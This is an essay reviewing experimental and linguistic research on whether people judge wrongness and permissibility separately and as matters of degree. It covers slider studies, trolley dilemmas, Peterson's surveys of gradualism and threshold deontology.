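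However, the researchers didn't change anyone's rights or character in the stories to see whether the judgments changed too. They also never asked the same participants about both rights and character. Part of the pattern may come from the wording of the questions. "Does she have the right to do it?" means nearly the same as "is she permitted to do it?", so the first answer would predict the second even if neither judgment were based on the other.

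The two judgments are also not fully separate. In Experiment 3, the more permissible people considered an act, the more right they considered it, even after controlling for the other ratings. Wrongness cannot depend on character alone either. Malle cites a study by Uhlmann and Zhu in which people judged stealing a dead chicken more immoral than having sex with one, but thought the sex revealed more about the person's bad or abnormal character.

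### What the slider averages can establish

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they are trying to infer categories, such as "wrong" and "permissible", from continuous ratings. The inference depends on where they put the zero point. Their zero point, 53.5, is a poor choice because it depends on which questions they included. On the original sliders, suberogatory acts averaged about 62 for permissibility. Low ratings of obligation pulled the overall average down. Without them, the average would have been about 67, and the same 62 would have counted as slightly impermissible.

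The finding doesn't depend on this choice, because the slider in Experiment 1a had a midpoint of 50 labelled "neither permissible nor impermissible". Participants rated the suberogatory acts about 12 points to the permissible side of the midpoint and 14 points to the bad side.

A harder problem is that averaging can produce a combination of opinions that nobody holds. Suppose two groups of people rate the passenger's refusal as follows.

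| Group | Share of participants | Goodness | Permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 10 | 20 |
| Relaxed | 60% | 55 | 90 |
| Everyone | 100% | 37 | 62 |

The averages in the last row are almost the same as those in Experiment 1a. On average the act is bad and permissible, but the strict group thinks it is bad and impermissible, and the relaxed group thinks it is permissible and not bad at all. Everyone's answers would fit the view that "wrong" just means "impermissible".

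To show that people think some wrong acts are permitted, researchers need to count the people who rate the same act on the wrong side of one slider and the permissible side of the other. Asking both questions in yes-or-no form would be better still, because the midpoint in Experiments 3 and 4 meant "unsure" or "not a clear case". A rating of 60 for permissibility could therefore come from someone who leans towards "permissible" but isn't confident.

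### Studies that found little difference

Several earlier studies suggested that the wording of a moral question hardly matters. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave 740 people fifteen stories about trolley problems, incest, cannibalism, lying, drunk driving and other matters. Each person rated how much they agreed that the acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", with the same adjective used for every story. On a nine-point scale, the average was 5.81 for "wrong" and 5.59 for "forbidden". The choice of adjective accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

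The order of the stories could affect ratings much more than the choice between "wrong" and "forbidden" did. People rated the three trolley cases 3.73 on average if they read the side-track case first and 4.90 if they read it last.

But the gap was wider for some stories than for others. For stories about eating sloppily in private or in public, the average was 4.00 for "wrong" and 3.41 for "forbidden". For taboo acts that harm nobody, such as incest between consenting adults, both averages were 6.17. Eating sloppily is the closest in the set to a suberogatory act, since it may be offensive but most people would say it's up to the eater. Still, both averages for eating sloppily were below the midpoint of 5, so people on the whole did not agree that it was wrong. Changing the adjective did not move the average across the midpoint for any group of stories.

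In *It's not right but it's permitted* (Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, 2017), 660 participants read about someone who could prevent a large harm by committing a smaller wrong. Each participant rated the act on seven-point scales for wrongness, blame, impermissibility and unacceptability, and also rated whether the person should do it and whether it was the best action. Only the last two questions produced clearly harsher judgments than the others.

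Each dilemma came in three versions, in which the act was legal, carried a four-year prison sentence, or had no stated legal status. People judged the act more harshly when it was illegal, whichever term they used. But legal status explained about 3.1% of the variation in ratings of impermissibility and only 1.5% in ratings of wrongness. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal conclude that the terms are not interchangeable. The evidence for this is fragile, because the difference between terms was not significant when they analysed the data by dilemma instead of by participant. They also excluded more than half of the people they recruited because those people had not taken the legal information into account.

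If the law does affect judgments of impermissibility more than judgments of wrongness, that fits the idea that permissibility depends on rules. It also suggests a less interesting explanation of the results for suberogatory acts. Some people may read "permissible" as "legal" even when the question says "morally permissible", and may think of a legal right when asked whether the passenger has a right to the seat. They would then be saying only that some immoral acts are legal, which nobody disputes.

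In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery mainly studied whether people judge careless acts more harshly when they turn out badly. In one story, a mother leaves her two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes. Some of the 196 participants read that the child drowned, and others that nothing happened. The bad outcome raised ratings of wrongness by 0.44 standard deviations and ratings of impermissibility by 0.26, but the second effect was not statistically significant. When another 95 people judged both versions, the effects fell to 0.16 and 0.06, and the great majority gave the two mothers identical ratings.

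In this study's second story, about a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead, permissibility ratings differed significantly from wrongness ratings, so Murray and colleagues go too far when they cite the study as finding no significant difference between the two. The outcome also seemed to matter somewhat more for wrongness than for permissibility in both stories, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

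### A mismatch in the trolley problem

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) found a more striking difference, using a version of the trolley problem in which someone can throw a switch to divert the trolley. Malle reports that 65% of one group said throwing the switch was permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a similar group should have called it wrong, but 49% did.

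The two percentages add up to 114. If both groups would have answered both questions the same way, at least 14% of people think that throwing the switch is both permissible and wrong. This inference has an advantage over the one from slider averages, because it uses yes-or-no answers and the overlap can't come from mixing people with different opinions.

It is less secure than it looks, however. The first group judged an act that the person was still considering, while the second group learned what the person had decided. People may judge a death more harshly once it has happened. The sample was also fairly small, with 316 participants across two experiments that compared human agents with robots. If about 80 people answered each question, the 14-point excess would be less than twice its standard error.

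In a later summary of the same research, Scheutz and Malle reported that 71% found the sacrifice permissible and 70% found it not wrong. These nearly identical figures apparently combine the answers about humans and robots, so any mismatch may be limited to human agents. People might judge a human's reasons and character in a way they don't judge a robot's.

Participants' explanations support only half of the proposed division between the two judgments. According to Malle, people referred to the agent's mental states more often when explaining wrongness than when explaining permissibility, which fits the idea that wrongness depends on reasons. But they also referred to norms more often when explaining wrongness, and they explained permissibility mainly by good or bad consequences. If permissibility depended on rights and rules, and wrongness on character, people should have referred to norms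 more often when explaining permissibility.

Dilemmas about sacrifice also reveal a difference between permitting an act and recommending it. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, review a study by Royzman and colleagues that used short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who solved more of the puzzles were more likely to say that sacrificing one person to save several was permissible but optional, though no more likely to say that it was required.

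In their own experiment, Gouiran and Cova asked 428 people separately whether a sacrifice was permissible, whether it was the best option and whether it was a duty. The results varied with the measure of reflective thinking. On two measures, more reflective people were slightly less likely to call the sacrifice best or a duty, but no more or less likely to call it permissible. On a third, a puzzle test of the kind Royzman and colleagues used, they were slightly more likely to call it permissible and also more likely to call it best.

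Even a consistent result would not show that permitted acts can be wrong. On the all-or-nothing view, an act and its alternative can both be permitted, so "permissible but not required" means "optional". Gouiran and Cova also found that more reflective people tended to be more lenient about minor wrongs, such as not cleaning up after a dog in a park. People rated how wrong these acts were, so leniency seems to soften judgments of wrongness as well as permissibility.

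### Poor measures or poorly chosen cases

Malle thinks that people can distinguish wrongness from permissibility, and so does Murray's team, but they disagree about why most studies have missed the distinction. Malle blames the method, because permissibility is normally a yes-or-no question about a future act. Participants asked to rate a completed act on a scale may therefore treat "how permissible was it?" as another way of asking "how bad was it?"

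Murray and colleagues argue that most studies could not reveal a difference between permissibility and wrongness because they used killings, thefts, lies and careless accidents, in which no one has a right to do the questionable thing. A mother, for example, has no right to leave a toddler alone by a bath. Their own participants used sliders to judge completed acts, and still gave different answers about wrongness and permissibility.

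That result shows that rating scales and questions asked after the act don't always hide the distinction, but they may still make it harder to see. When Murray and colleagues used sacrificial dilemmas, they found no similar separation between badness and permissibility. Malle did find a mismatch in a sacrificial dilemma, using yes-or-no answers and asking about permissibility before the act. So changing the cases may not be the only way to bring out the distinction.

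Malle has called for an experiment that varies both the timing of the questions and the form of the answers. Adding Murray's cases would make it more informative. If the mismatch in the switch case comes from the method, it should shrink when everyone judges a completed act on a scale. If people's answers depend instead on the case, they should say that the passenger acts wrongly but permissibly, whatever the timing and the form of the answers, and should rarely say this about the trolley.

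### A permitted act that is worse than a forbidden one

Even clear evidence that people call some permitted acts wrong would be compatible with a single scale of badness, because the words "wrong" and "forbidden" could have different cut-offs on it. Suppose people call an act wrong if its badness is above 3 and forbidden if it is above 6. If refusing to give up a plane seat has a badness of 4, it is wrong but permitted. Someone who uses the words this way needs a sense of how bad acts are, but no separate sense of what people have a right to do.

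A crossover would be much harder to explain. This is a case in which someone permits one act, forbids another, and judges the permitted act to be the worse of the two. Call the permitted act *A* and the forbidden act *B*, let *s* stand for how bad each seems, and let *c* be the cut-off for "forbidden". Then

*s*ᴬ ≤ *c* < *s*ᴮ

so *B* must seem worse than *A*. Adding another cut-off for "wrong" makes no difference, because *A* and *B* would still be on opposite sides of *c*.

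Jamie's refusal to donate a kidney might be an example. Many people would say that Jamie may keep the kidney, and that breaking a lunch promise for no good reason is forbidden. If they also think that letting a cousin die is worse than leaving a friend alone in a restaurant, their judgments cross over, because they judge a permitted act worse than a forbidden one. This requires judging the act worse overall, not just more harmful, so there is no crossover if a person thinks the burden of donating makes Jamie's refusal less bad than the broken promise.

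One set of answers wouldn't be enough, since someone whose sense of badness is noisy can give inconsistent answers by chance. A crossover is robust if the same person repeats it on most occasions. In the noisy cut-off model, people call an act forbidden more than half the time only if its average badness is above the cut-off. Someone who usually permits *A* and usually forbids *B* should therefore usually judge *B* to be worse, even if one act's badness is noisier than the other's.

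It is also important to compare each person's own answers. Most people can judge one act permissible, most can judge the other impermissible, and most can judge the first more wrong, even if no one person makes all three judgments.

| Person | Act *A* | Act *B* | Worse act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | allowed | forbidden | *B* |
| Ben | allowed | allowed | *A* |
| Carl | forbidden | forbidden | *A* |
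| Majority | allowed | forbidden | *A* |

Each person's answers fit a single scale with one cut-off. Ben thinks neither act is bad enough to forbid, and Carl thinks both are. But two of the three allow *A*, two forbid *B*, and two consider *A* worse. A researcher who had only the percentages would see a crossover that doesn't appear in any individual's answers.

Murray and colleagues chose situations in which every option was plausibly permissible, so their experiments can't show a crossover. A test also needs minor acts that are clearly forbidden. O'Hara and colleagues included a wide range of acts and report no significant overall interaction between the adjective and the story, which means there was no clear sign that people ordered the acts differently when judging them "forbidden" rather than "wrong". This counts somewhat against crossovers being common, but hardly any of the fifteen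 stories involved a person exercising a right.

A defender of the cut-off view could allow for a crossover by letting the cut-off vary between situations, so that it might be very high for decisions about one's own body and low for promises. Jamie's refusal could then have a badness of 7 and a cut-off of 9, while the broken promise has a badness of 3 and a cut-off of 2. This works, but only because rights now help determine the cut-off, which is most of what the defenders of separate judgments wanted.

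The remaining disagreement is whether an act that someone has a right to do becomes forbidden once it is bad enough. The man with the well could be refusing water for the town's gardens, for its crops, or for people who will otherwise die of thirst. If there is a cut-off, however high, people should stop saying that he may refuse once the need is serious enough. If permissibility depends only on his right to the water, they should keep saying that he may, while judging the refusal more and more wrong.

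## Whether people use "wrong" and "forbidden" as words of degree

Some of the disagreement about permissibility is about how people talk. Berker says no act is "more required" than another or "somewhat forbidden", whereas Peterson thinks people call some acts somewhat right and somewhat wrong, and mean it. Researchers can test such claims by counting phrases, asking people what moral words imply, or giving them acts to describe.

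This is indirect evidence about judgment. A phrase may be rare because it makes no sense, or only because people have a better way to say the same thing. Someone who calls an act "a bit wrong" may mean that it is a minor wrong, that it is a borderline case, or that there were reasons for and against it.

### Degree phrases in ordinary English

Malle searched the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a collection of about a billion words, for phrases of degree. These included "how bad", "pretty bad" and "worse", and the matching phrases for norm words, such as "how permissible" and "more permissible". "Bad" appeared 216 times more often in phrases of degree than in categorical ones. For "permissible" and other norm words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5.

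The ratio of degree phrases to categorical ones is far higher for "bad" than for the norm words, but people do use degree phrases with norm words too. A ratio of 0.2 means one degree phrase for every five categorical ones, and at 1.5, degree phrases are more common. The ratios also depend on which phrases count as categorical. Plain uses such as "that's bad" and "a bad idea" are very common, so the ratio for "bad" could hardly reach 216 if they all counted as categorical. The comparison between the words therefore matters more than any single ratio.

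Klecha's count of the spoken part of the same corpus, in *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals*, is easier to interpret because it gives the share of an adjective's uses that come with each of 14 words of degree.

| Adjective | Uses with "more" or "-er" | Uses with "very" |
|---|---|---|
| big | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| important | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| dead | 0.27% | 0.07% |
| right | 0.06% | 0.06% |

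The 14 words together accompany about 30% of the uses of "big" but less than 1% of the uses of "right", mostly in the phrase "quite right". On this measure, people grade "right" about as rarely as they grade "dead". But the count covers every sense of the adjective, including nonmoral ones such as "the right answer" and "the right hand". The table also has no figures for "wrong" or "forbidden". Malle thinks people often treat wrongness as categorical too, though less so than permissibility.

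People occasionally grade words that don't seem to allow it. Klecha explains these uses as "coercion", in which the listener finds some scale that goes naturally with the word. A patient who is "too dead" to resuscitate may have died too long ago, and a woman who is "very pregnant" is close to giving birth. Neither phrase shows that death or pregnancy comes in degrees. Berker could say the same about "more forbidden", which might mean that the rule is stricter or the penalty heavier. But this reply can explain away any example, unless there is independent evidence that the word has changed its meaning.

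There is some evidence of this kind for words close to "required". In *Very necessary*, Rajestari, Dobnik and colleagues studied adjectives that other linguists had classed as non-gradable. They searched more than two billion words from British websites and found 740 instances of "very necessary", 177 of "very crucial" and 136 of "very essential". They found no instances of "very compulsory", although "compulsory" appears about 42,000 times.

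They conclude that "very" goes with most of these adjectives more than chance would predict, but their test picks out pairings that are rarer than chance as well as more common ones, so even "very compulsory" passes it. "Very essential" appears less often than the roughly 197 times expected if "very" were scattered at random through the texts. "Very necessary" appears 740 times, more than the expected 302. The counts therefore show that people occasionally grade "necessary", but provide no evidence that they grade "compulsory", which is much closer in meaning to "obligatory".

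Rajestari and colleagues also asked 120 native speakers to replace adjectives with the closest synonym. One passage described lodgings that came with "all the necessary bedding". Eight people replaced "necessary" with "required", and one with "important". When the researchers added "very" before "necessary", one person chose "required" and seven chose "important". When they deleted "very" from a passage about a caving club, "important" fell from eight answers to two and "required" rose from one to four.

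These are small numbers from two passages, but they suggest that when people add a degree modifier to a word for a requirement, the word comes to express importance. If "forbidden" works the same way, "very forbidden" means something like "very serious", and Berker can accept the phrase without accepting that forbiddenness comes in degrees.

### Moral adjectives and their thresholds

Other moral words are clearly gradable. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017), in *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, apply linguists' standard tests to words such as "ethical", "virtuous", "cruel" and "despicable". It makes sense to say that an act was ethical but could have been more ethical, or that a person is tall but could be taller, but not, strictly speaking, that a glass is full but could be fuller. So "ethical" seems to mean "beyond a certain threshold", as "tall" does, rather than "at the top of the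 scale", as "full" does.

The threshold for "tall" depends on the group being compared, but moral thresholds don't seem to change in this way. Calling an act "generous for a miser" suggests that it isn't really generous. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz propose that whether someone counts an act as despicable depends on that person's moral values, not on the acts it is compared with.

If this is correct, it weakens Norcross's comparison between "right" and "tall". It also supports the suspicion that the students who rated poisoning a dog more leniently in a list with murders had changed only how they used the rating scale. However, the linguistic evidence here comes from judging which sentences sound odd, a much less sensitive test than asking dozens of people for ratings.

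The adjectives in this analysis are mostly evaluative words, and "forbidden" is not among them. Linguistic tests also don't settle whether "right" is a matter of degree. *The Semantics of Good and Right as Gradable Adjectives* (2020) argues that "good" and "right" both grade things, but that "right" has only two grades, like a pass-fail course, while "good" has a scale of more and less. On this account, "right" could belong to the same family of words as "good" and still be all or nothing.

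### From "frowned upon" to "forbidden"

English speakers can say "frowned upon" instead of "slightly forbidden", so the rarity of degree phrases with norm words may show only that people express degrees of prohibition by choosing a different word. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* used four studies to test whether people agree on the order of these words.

In the first study, 120 people received either words for prohibited actions or words for prescribed ones. The prohibition list had 23 words, including a few for permitted actions, such as "allowed". Participants dragged them into order from "very strongly prohibited" to "not prohibited". The instructions gave killing someone out of hatred and sitting at the back of a cinema as examples of these two extremes.

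The average correlation between one person's order and the group's was 0.76 for prohibitions and 0.60 for prescriptions. Correlations this high would be unlikely if the words were just synonyms, because each person's order would then be more or less arbitrary. Malle calculated the same correlation for earlier studies in which people judged how bad various acts were, and got 0.72. So people agree about the relative strength of "unacceptable" and "barred" about as well as they agree about the badness of acts.

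Ranking forces people to put words in order even if they see no difference between them. So in the second study, about 400 other people rated shorter lists of words from 1 to 10, and could give the same rating to as many words as they liked. For the words that appeared in both studies, the correlation between average rank and average rating was 0.98, which shows that the order isn't a product of the ranking task. This correlation is between averages for each word, so individuals may have agreed less closely. A word's rating also hardly changed when the other words on the list were different.

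For the final scale, Malle had 190 people rank and then rate eight words. Some people got prohibitions and others got prescriptions. For the ratings, they imagined joining a new community and hearing someone say, for example, "Doing this is barred". They then rated from 1 to 11 how strongly the community tries to deter members from doing it or, for a prescription, how strongly it wants them to do it. Malle kept words whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in either task.

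| Prohibition | Average strength | Prescription | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| frowned upon | 4.25 | suggested | 5.36 |
| objectionable | 5.89 | encouraged | 6.31 |
| unacceptable | 7.31 | called for | 7.31 |
| barred | 9.47 | expected | 8.87 |
| forbidden | 10.58 | required | 10.30 |

The number five has no special significance. A study with thousands of participants would have narrower confidence intervals and could separate more words, and Malle added weak prescriptions such as "suggested" to fill a gap at the bottom of that scale. The important result is that the words stayed in the same order across different people, tasks and lists.

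It is less clear whether the distances between the ratings are meaningful. "Barred" was rated about twice as far from "unacceptable" as from "forbidden", but the scale stopped at 11, so "forbidden" could not be rated much higher. Malle leaves open whether equal differences in the ratings represent equal differences in strength. For now, the studies support an ordering of prohibitions more firmly than a graded scale.

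### Strong rules and degrees of permissibility

The ratings measure how strongly a community tries to deter an act, which may have little to do with whether its members are allowed to do it. Suppose a university forbids both plagiarism and eating in the library. It expels students for plagiarism but only asks those eating in the library to put their food away. The rule against plagiarism is much stronger, but the answer to both "May I eat here?" and "May I copy this essay?" is no.

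A defender of all-or-nothing permissibility can therefore accept all four of Malle's studies. Rules differ in strength, and breaking a stronger rule is more serious, but this doesn't require one act to be more forbidden than another. Hurka likewise says that violating a stronger duty is more serious, and Malle makes a similar prediction, that we can tell from a norm's strength how bad or wrong it is to violate it.

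The weaker words on the scale create a different problem for the idea that the whole scale measures impermissibility. Many people would frown upon the passenger who keeps the plane seat but agree that the passenger may keep it. If "frowned upon" describes permitted acts, the scale runs from mild disapproval of permitted acts to outright prohibition, with the line between permitted and forbidden somewhere in the middle, as the cut-off view holds. This also fits the view that people make two separate judgments, if they frown upon an act for one reason and forbid it for another.

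Malle's participants judged only how strong the norms were. Another study could use the same words and ask whether a member of the community may do the act, to find where acts stop being permitted. If nearly everyone says yes for "frowned upon" and no for "unacceptable", permissibility changes abruptly while the strength of the norm rises steadily. A gradual change in each person's answers, such as "you may, more or less", would be better evidence for degrees of permissibility.

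A gradual change in ratings of "forbidden" may simply reflect how many people are seen doing the act. Wong, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *"Must" people reason logically with "permission" in daily situations?*, showed 150 English speakers pictures of eight students, some of whom wore a red tie. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well sentences such as "It is forbidden for students to wear a red tie" described the picture. As the number of red ties increased, agreement with "forbidden" fell and agreement with "obligatory" rose.

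The participants didn't know the rule and had to guess it from what the students were doing, so the ratings presumably reflect how well each rule fitted the evidence, rather than a belief that ties become less forbidden with each student who wears one. The same thing could happen when people rate how forbidden a real act is, if they are unsure of the rule.

### Peterson's three surveys

Peterson argues that the meaning of words tracks their use. So if people sincerely and persistently call acts somewhat right and somewhat wrong, that is a strong reason to think rightness and wrongness come in degrees. To find out whether people talk this way, Peterson surveyed 715 engineering ethics students in 2019, another 578 in 2020, and 182 Americans who had voted in the 2016 election.

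In one task, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with general statements. The statement about morality was that rightness and wrongness come in degrees, that the boundary between right and wrong acts is not always sharp, and that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. Other statements made matching claims about colours, science and mathematics.

| Statement about | 2019 students | 2020 students | Voters |
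|---|---|---|---|
| colours | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| right and wrong | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| scientific evidence | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| scientific facts | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| mathematical truth | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

People clearly think morality is more like colour than like mathematics in this respect, although the difference between morality and colour was also significant among the voters. Respondents also tended to say that rightness comes in degrees even where there is no disagreement, so they weren't just reporting that people disagree about morality. But the statement combines three claims, and only the last is gradualism. Someone who thinks murder is more wrong than speeding, or that there are borderline cases, has good reason to agree with most of it.

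The surveys also asked about particular acts. In the largest survey, 91% said that a man who lied to an employer about his qualifications acted wrongly, and 6% said that he acted rightly to some degree and wrongly to some degree. The mixed answer was much more common when someone broke a rule for a good reason; 69% chose it for a man who drives 15 miles an hour above the speed limit to take his wife to hospital when she is in severe pain, and 72% chose it for an airline captain who lies to passengers to prevent a panic. Fewer people, 43%, chose it for a driver who speeds to catch a flight.

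Peterson reports that only 4% of the people in this survey persistently used "right" and "wrong" as words without degrees. That sounds decisive, but it is a demanding standard, because a person who usually gives all-or-nothing answers fails it by giving a graded one now and then. If everyone chose a graded answer just three times in ten, independently on each of nine questions, the share who never chose one would be

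0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04

or 4%. The real answers varied a great deal from question to question, so this isn't a model of the survey. It shows that the 4% figure is compatible with people using the words categorically most of the time. The answers about particular acts are more informative, and they suggest that people grade some acts and not others, as gradualism predicts.

### Judging similarity without words of degree

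People might call an act partly right only because the survey suggested the idea. Peterson therefore gave the 2019 students a task that didn't mention degrees. They rated how similar the moral properties of two acts were. The instructions explained that two right acts or two wrong acts are very similar, and that a right act and a wrong one are not. The seven acts made 21 possible pairs, and each student rated four of them.

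Peterson then used multidimensional scaling, which maps items so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. The lie about qualifications was at one end of the map and two helpful acts were at the other, with the act of breaking a rule for a good reason in between. Peterson concludes that the results are incompatible with the binary theory, under which all the acts would fall into two clusters.

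They are not incompatible with it, because the map uses averages. Suppose every student thinks in binary terms and rates a pair 0 if the two acts have the same status and 6 if they don't. Everyone agrees about the lie and the helpful acts, but a share *p* of the students thinks that Adam was right to speed and the rest think he was wrong. The average distances are then

from the lie: 6*p*

from a helpful act: 6(1 − *p*)

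With *p* = 0.6, Adam's speeding is 3.6 from the lie and 2.4 from the helpful act. Whatever the value of *p*, these distances add up to 6, the distance between the lie and the helpful act, so Adam's speeding falls between them even though no student thinks it is partly wrong. Two disputed acts can also be far apart, since a student may approve of one and condemn the other. The individual ratings would help distinguish the explanations, because binary thinkers should give mostly extreme ratings and gradualists should give many in the middle.

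Peterson concedes that the similarity ratings can't rule out the possibility that right and wrong work like hot and cold, where some cold things are colder than others but nothing is both a bit hot and a bit cold. Peterson therefore relies on the direct questions, in which many people chose the mixed answer.

### How the wording changed the answers

The popularity of the mixed answer depends heavily on the format. In all three surveys, people completed a sentence about telling a lie that would have the best consequences. The graded answer was the most common each time, but its share fell from 88% with four options to 75% with five and 59% with six. Part of the fall may be due to the different groups of respondents, since only the last survey was of voters.

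The survey of voters in May 2021 included a more direct test. It described Anouska, who pressures her reluctant 80-year-old father into having a COVID vaccine by exaggerating the benefits and playing down some side effects. Of the people who chose from a list of answers, 46.5% said her behaviour was right to some degree but also wrong to some degree. Of the 87 who answered in their own words, only 16.1% reached a similar conclusion.

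Some of this gap arises because 29% of the written answers were ambiguous or gave no overall verdict. Without them, the graded share rises to about 23%, still less than half the share from the list. Some people did give graded verdicts unprompted, including one who wrote that the act was "a little right and a little wrong". But the people who called the act simply right and those who called it simply wrong each outnumbered those who gave a graded verdict.

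Peterson suggests that people may have a vague idea of gradualism that they can express only once someone has put it into words. People may also choose a middle answer because they are undecided or want to avoid a harsh verdict.

Another experiment in the same survey counts against Peterson's suggestion. Half of the respondents were given longer, more explicit options, which mentioned that there were reasons for and against the act and then gave a verdict "on balance" of right, wrong, or a bit of both. If people needed help to express gradualism, this wording should have provided it.

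| Act | Graded answers, short options | Graded answers, long options |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about qualifications | 10.5% | 27.6% |
| Speeding to the hospital | 49.5% | 12.6% |
| The captain's lie | 55.8% | 19.5% |

Graded answers became more common for the lie about qualifications but fell sharply for the other two acts. With about 90 people in each group, all three changes are too large to plausibly be due to sampling error. Peterson sees no obvious explanation for them.

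### Right in one respect and wrong in another

One explanation for the collapse is that many people had used the mixed answer to say that an act was right in one respect and wrong in another, for example that Adam was right to help his wife and wrong to break the speed limit. Among the short options, only "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree" included both points. The long options stated both points at the start, so people could then say that the act was right on balance.

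The way people use similar words supports this reading. Someone can be healthy with respect to blood pressure but not cholesterol, and "slightly sick" roughly means sick in some respect. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz think moral adjectives work the same way, so that "slightly unethical" means unethical in some respect and "perfectly ethical" means ethical in every respect. If "somewhat wrong" is like "slightly unethical", a person can sincerely call an act somewhat wrong while believing it was simply right, all things considered.

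Peterson rejects this reading, arguing that if people had been thinking about separate aspects of an act, more of them would have answered "I don't know" to the general question about lying, because it would have been unclear whether the question was about the whole act or a part of it. This isn't convincing. People who think that a lie is right in one way and wrong in another could choose an answer that meant almost exactly that, so they had no reason to answer "I don't know".

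Peterson also points out that people were about as willing to say that rightness comes in degrees as they were to say that colours do, and a colour's degrees don't seem to be a matter of separate aspects. But people may have agreed with the two statements for different reasons, especially since each made several claims at once.

The vaccine case is better evidence against the rival reading. The question asked for a conclusion "all things considered", and nearly half of those who chose from the list still gave the graded answer. Some may have ignored the phrase, but it would be rash to assume they all did. The rival reading also doesn't explain why the longer options made people more willing to call the lie about qualifications partly right, unless mentioning reasons in favour of the lie led them to imagine some.

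The surveys therefore give fairly good evidence that people will describe some acts as partly right and partly wrong, and weaker evidence that this is their final verdict. They give hardly any evidence about "forbidden", because the questions used "right" and "wrong". This doesn't matter if "permissible" means "right", as it does by Peterson's convention. But people who think an act can be wrong and still permitted could call Adam's speeding partly right while regarding it as strictly forbidden, or as fully permitted.

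If Adam asks whether he may drive that fast, even a gradualist has to answer him. Peterson lists several rules for deciding what to do when an act is partly right. One permits every act that isn't entirely wrong, and another permits an act only if it is not more wrong than right. Both rules turn a degree of rightness into a yes or a no by setting a cut-off.

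## Whether condemnation rises steadily with harm or jumps at a line

Suppose Maya secretly reads a friend's diary. If condemnation rises steadily with harm, people will condemn her much more for reading fifty pages than for reading one, because each page adds a little harm. If it rises in a single step, they will condemn her mainly for the betrayal of opening the diary, and the other forty-nine pages will hardly matter.

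Someone might also think that Maya must not read the diary out of curiosity, but may read it if the friend has gone missing and could be in danger. The wrong is the same in both cases, but in the second Maya could prevent more harm by reading the diary. On this view, the rule against reading diaries holds until that harm is great enough.

Experimenters can vary how much harm a wrong does, or how many lives are at stake in a dilemma, to see whether condemnation rises steadily or jumps at a certain point.

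### Rules that give way when enough is at stake

Deontologists believe some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Absolutists among them think no amount of good can make such an act permissible, while threshold deontologists think a large enough amount can.

Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) describes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version of threshold deontology. Moore holds that torturing an innocent person is wrong even if it would save two or three others from torture, but that it becomes permissible, and perhaps required, if it would save enough people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives an example in which the threshold lies somewhere between two lives and a thousand.

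Alexander objects that the threshold is arbitrary. If it is a thousand lives, it is hard to say why it isn't nine hundred or two thousand. The threshold also gives odd results in cases just below it. Suppose killing an innocent person is the only way to save 999 people. The killing is forbidden because it would save one life too few. But if someone drags a bystander into the same danger, a thousand people are at risk, and the killing that would save them all becomes permissible. A defender of the threshold could refuse to count people whom the killer put at risk, but would then need a reason for that exception too.

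The complaint about the number resembles Norcross's complaint about requiring people to give 10% of their income, and a defender can again reply that the line is fuzzy. But Alexander has a deeper worry. Hurd (2018) explains in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* that Alexander suspects deontologists add thresholds only to escape devastating counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports them. Making the threshold fuzzy would not answer this worry, because a fuzzy threshold would be just as ad hoc.

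Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, quotes a possible answer from the legal philosopher Charles Fried. Fried thinks the usual categories of right and wrong no longer apply in a catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to conclude that right and wrong are always matters of degree. This gives the theory a reason for an exception, but someone still has to decide how many deaths make a catastrophe.

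Some threshold deontologists let the threshold depend on how bad the act is, so that it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. For killing, a simple rule of this kind is that one may kill *m* people to save *n* others only if

*n*/*m* ≥ *k*

With *k* = 20, killing one person requires saving at least twenty, and killing two requires saving at least forty. The rule can also be written as

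*n* − *km* ≥ 0

which says that the lives saved must at least equal the lives taken, with each life taken counted *k* times. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the sliding version may collapse into a kind of consequentialism in which harm one does oneself has extra weight. It is also a cut-off on a graded scale. A deontologist can insist that the explanation is still different, since the rule forbids killing and the numbers only determine when it yields, but the verdicts would be the same.

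Thresholds can limit permissions as well as prohibitions, so a man with a well could lose his right to refuse others water once refusing would be disastrous enough.

### A drop or a teaspoon

Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, tested whether dosage matters more for some kinds of wrong than for others. They compared harms, such as violence, with what psychologists call purity violations, such as sacrilege and deviant sex. They proposed that people think about impurity as they think about contamination. Many people would hate to wear a sweater that once belonged to someone repellent, however often it had been washed. If moral impurity works like this, a trace should seem nearly as bad as a large amount.

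Across three studies, 426 American adults used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how wrong various acts were. Each harmful act was matched with a purity violation, and the dosage of both was varied with the same words, such as "small" and "large". For example, a person throws a small or large rock at a farm animal, or eats a small or large amount of flesh from a dead person.

| Study | Participants | Rise in wrongness at the higher dosage: harms | Rise in wrongness at the higher dosage: purity violations |
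|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

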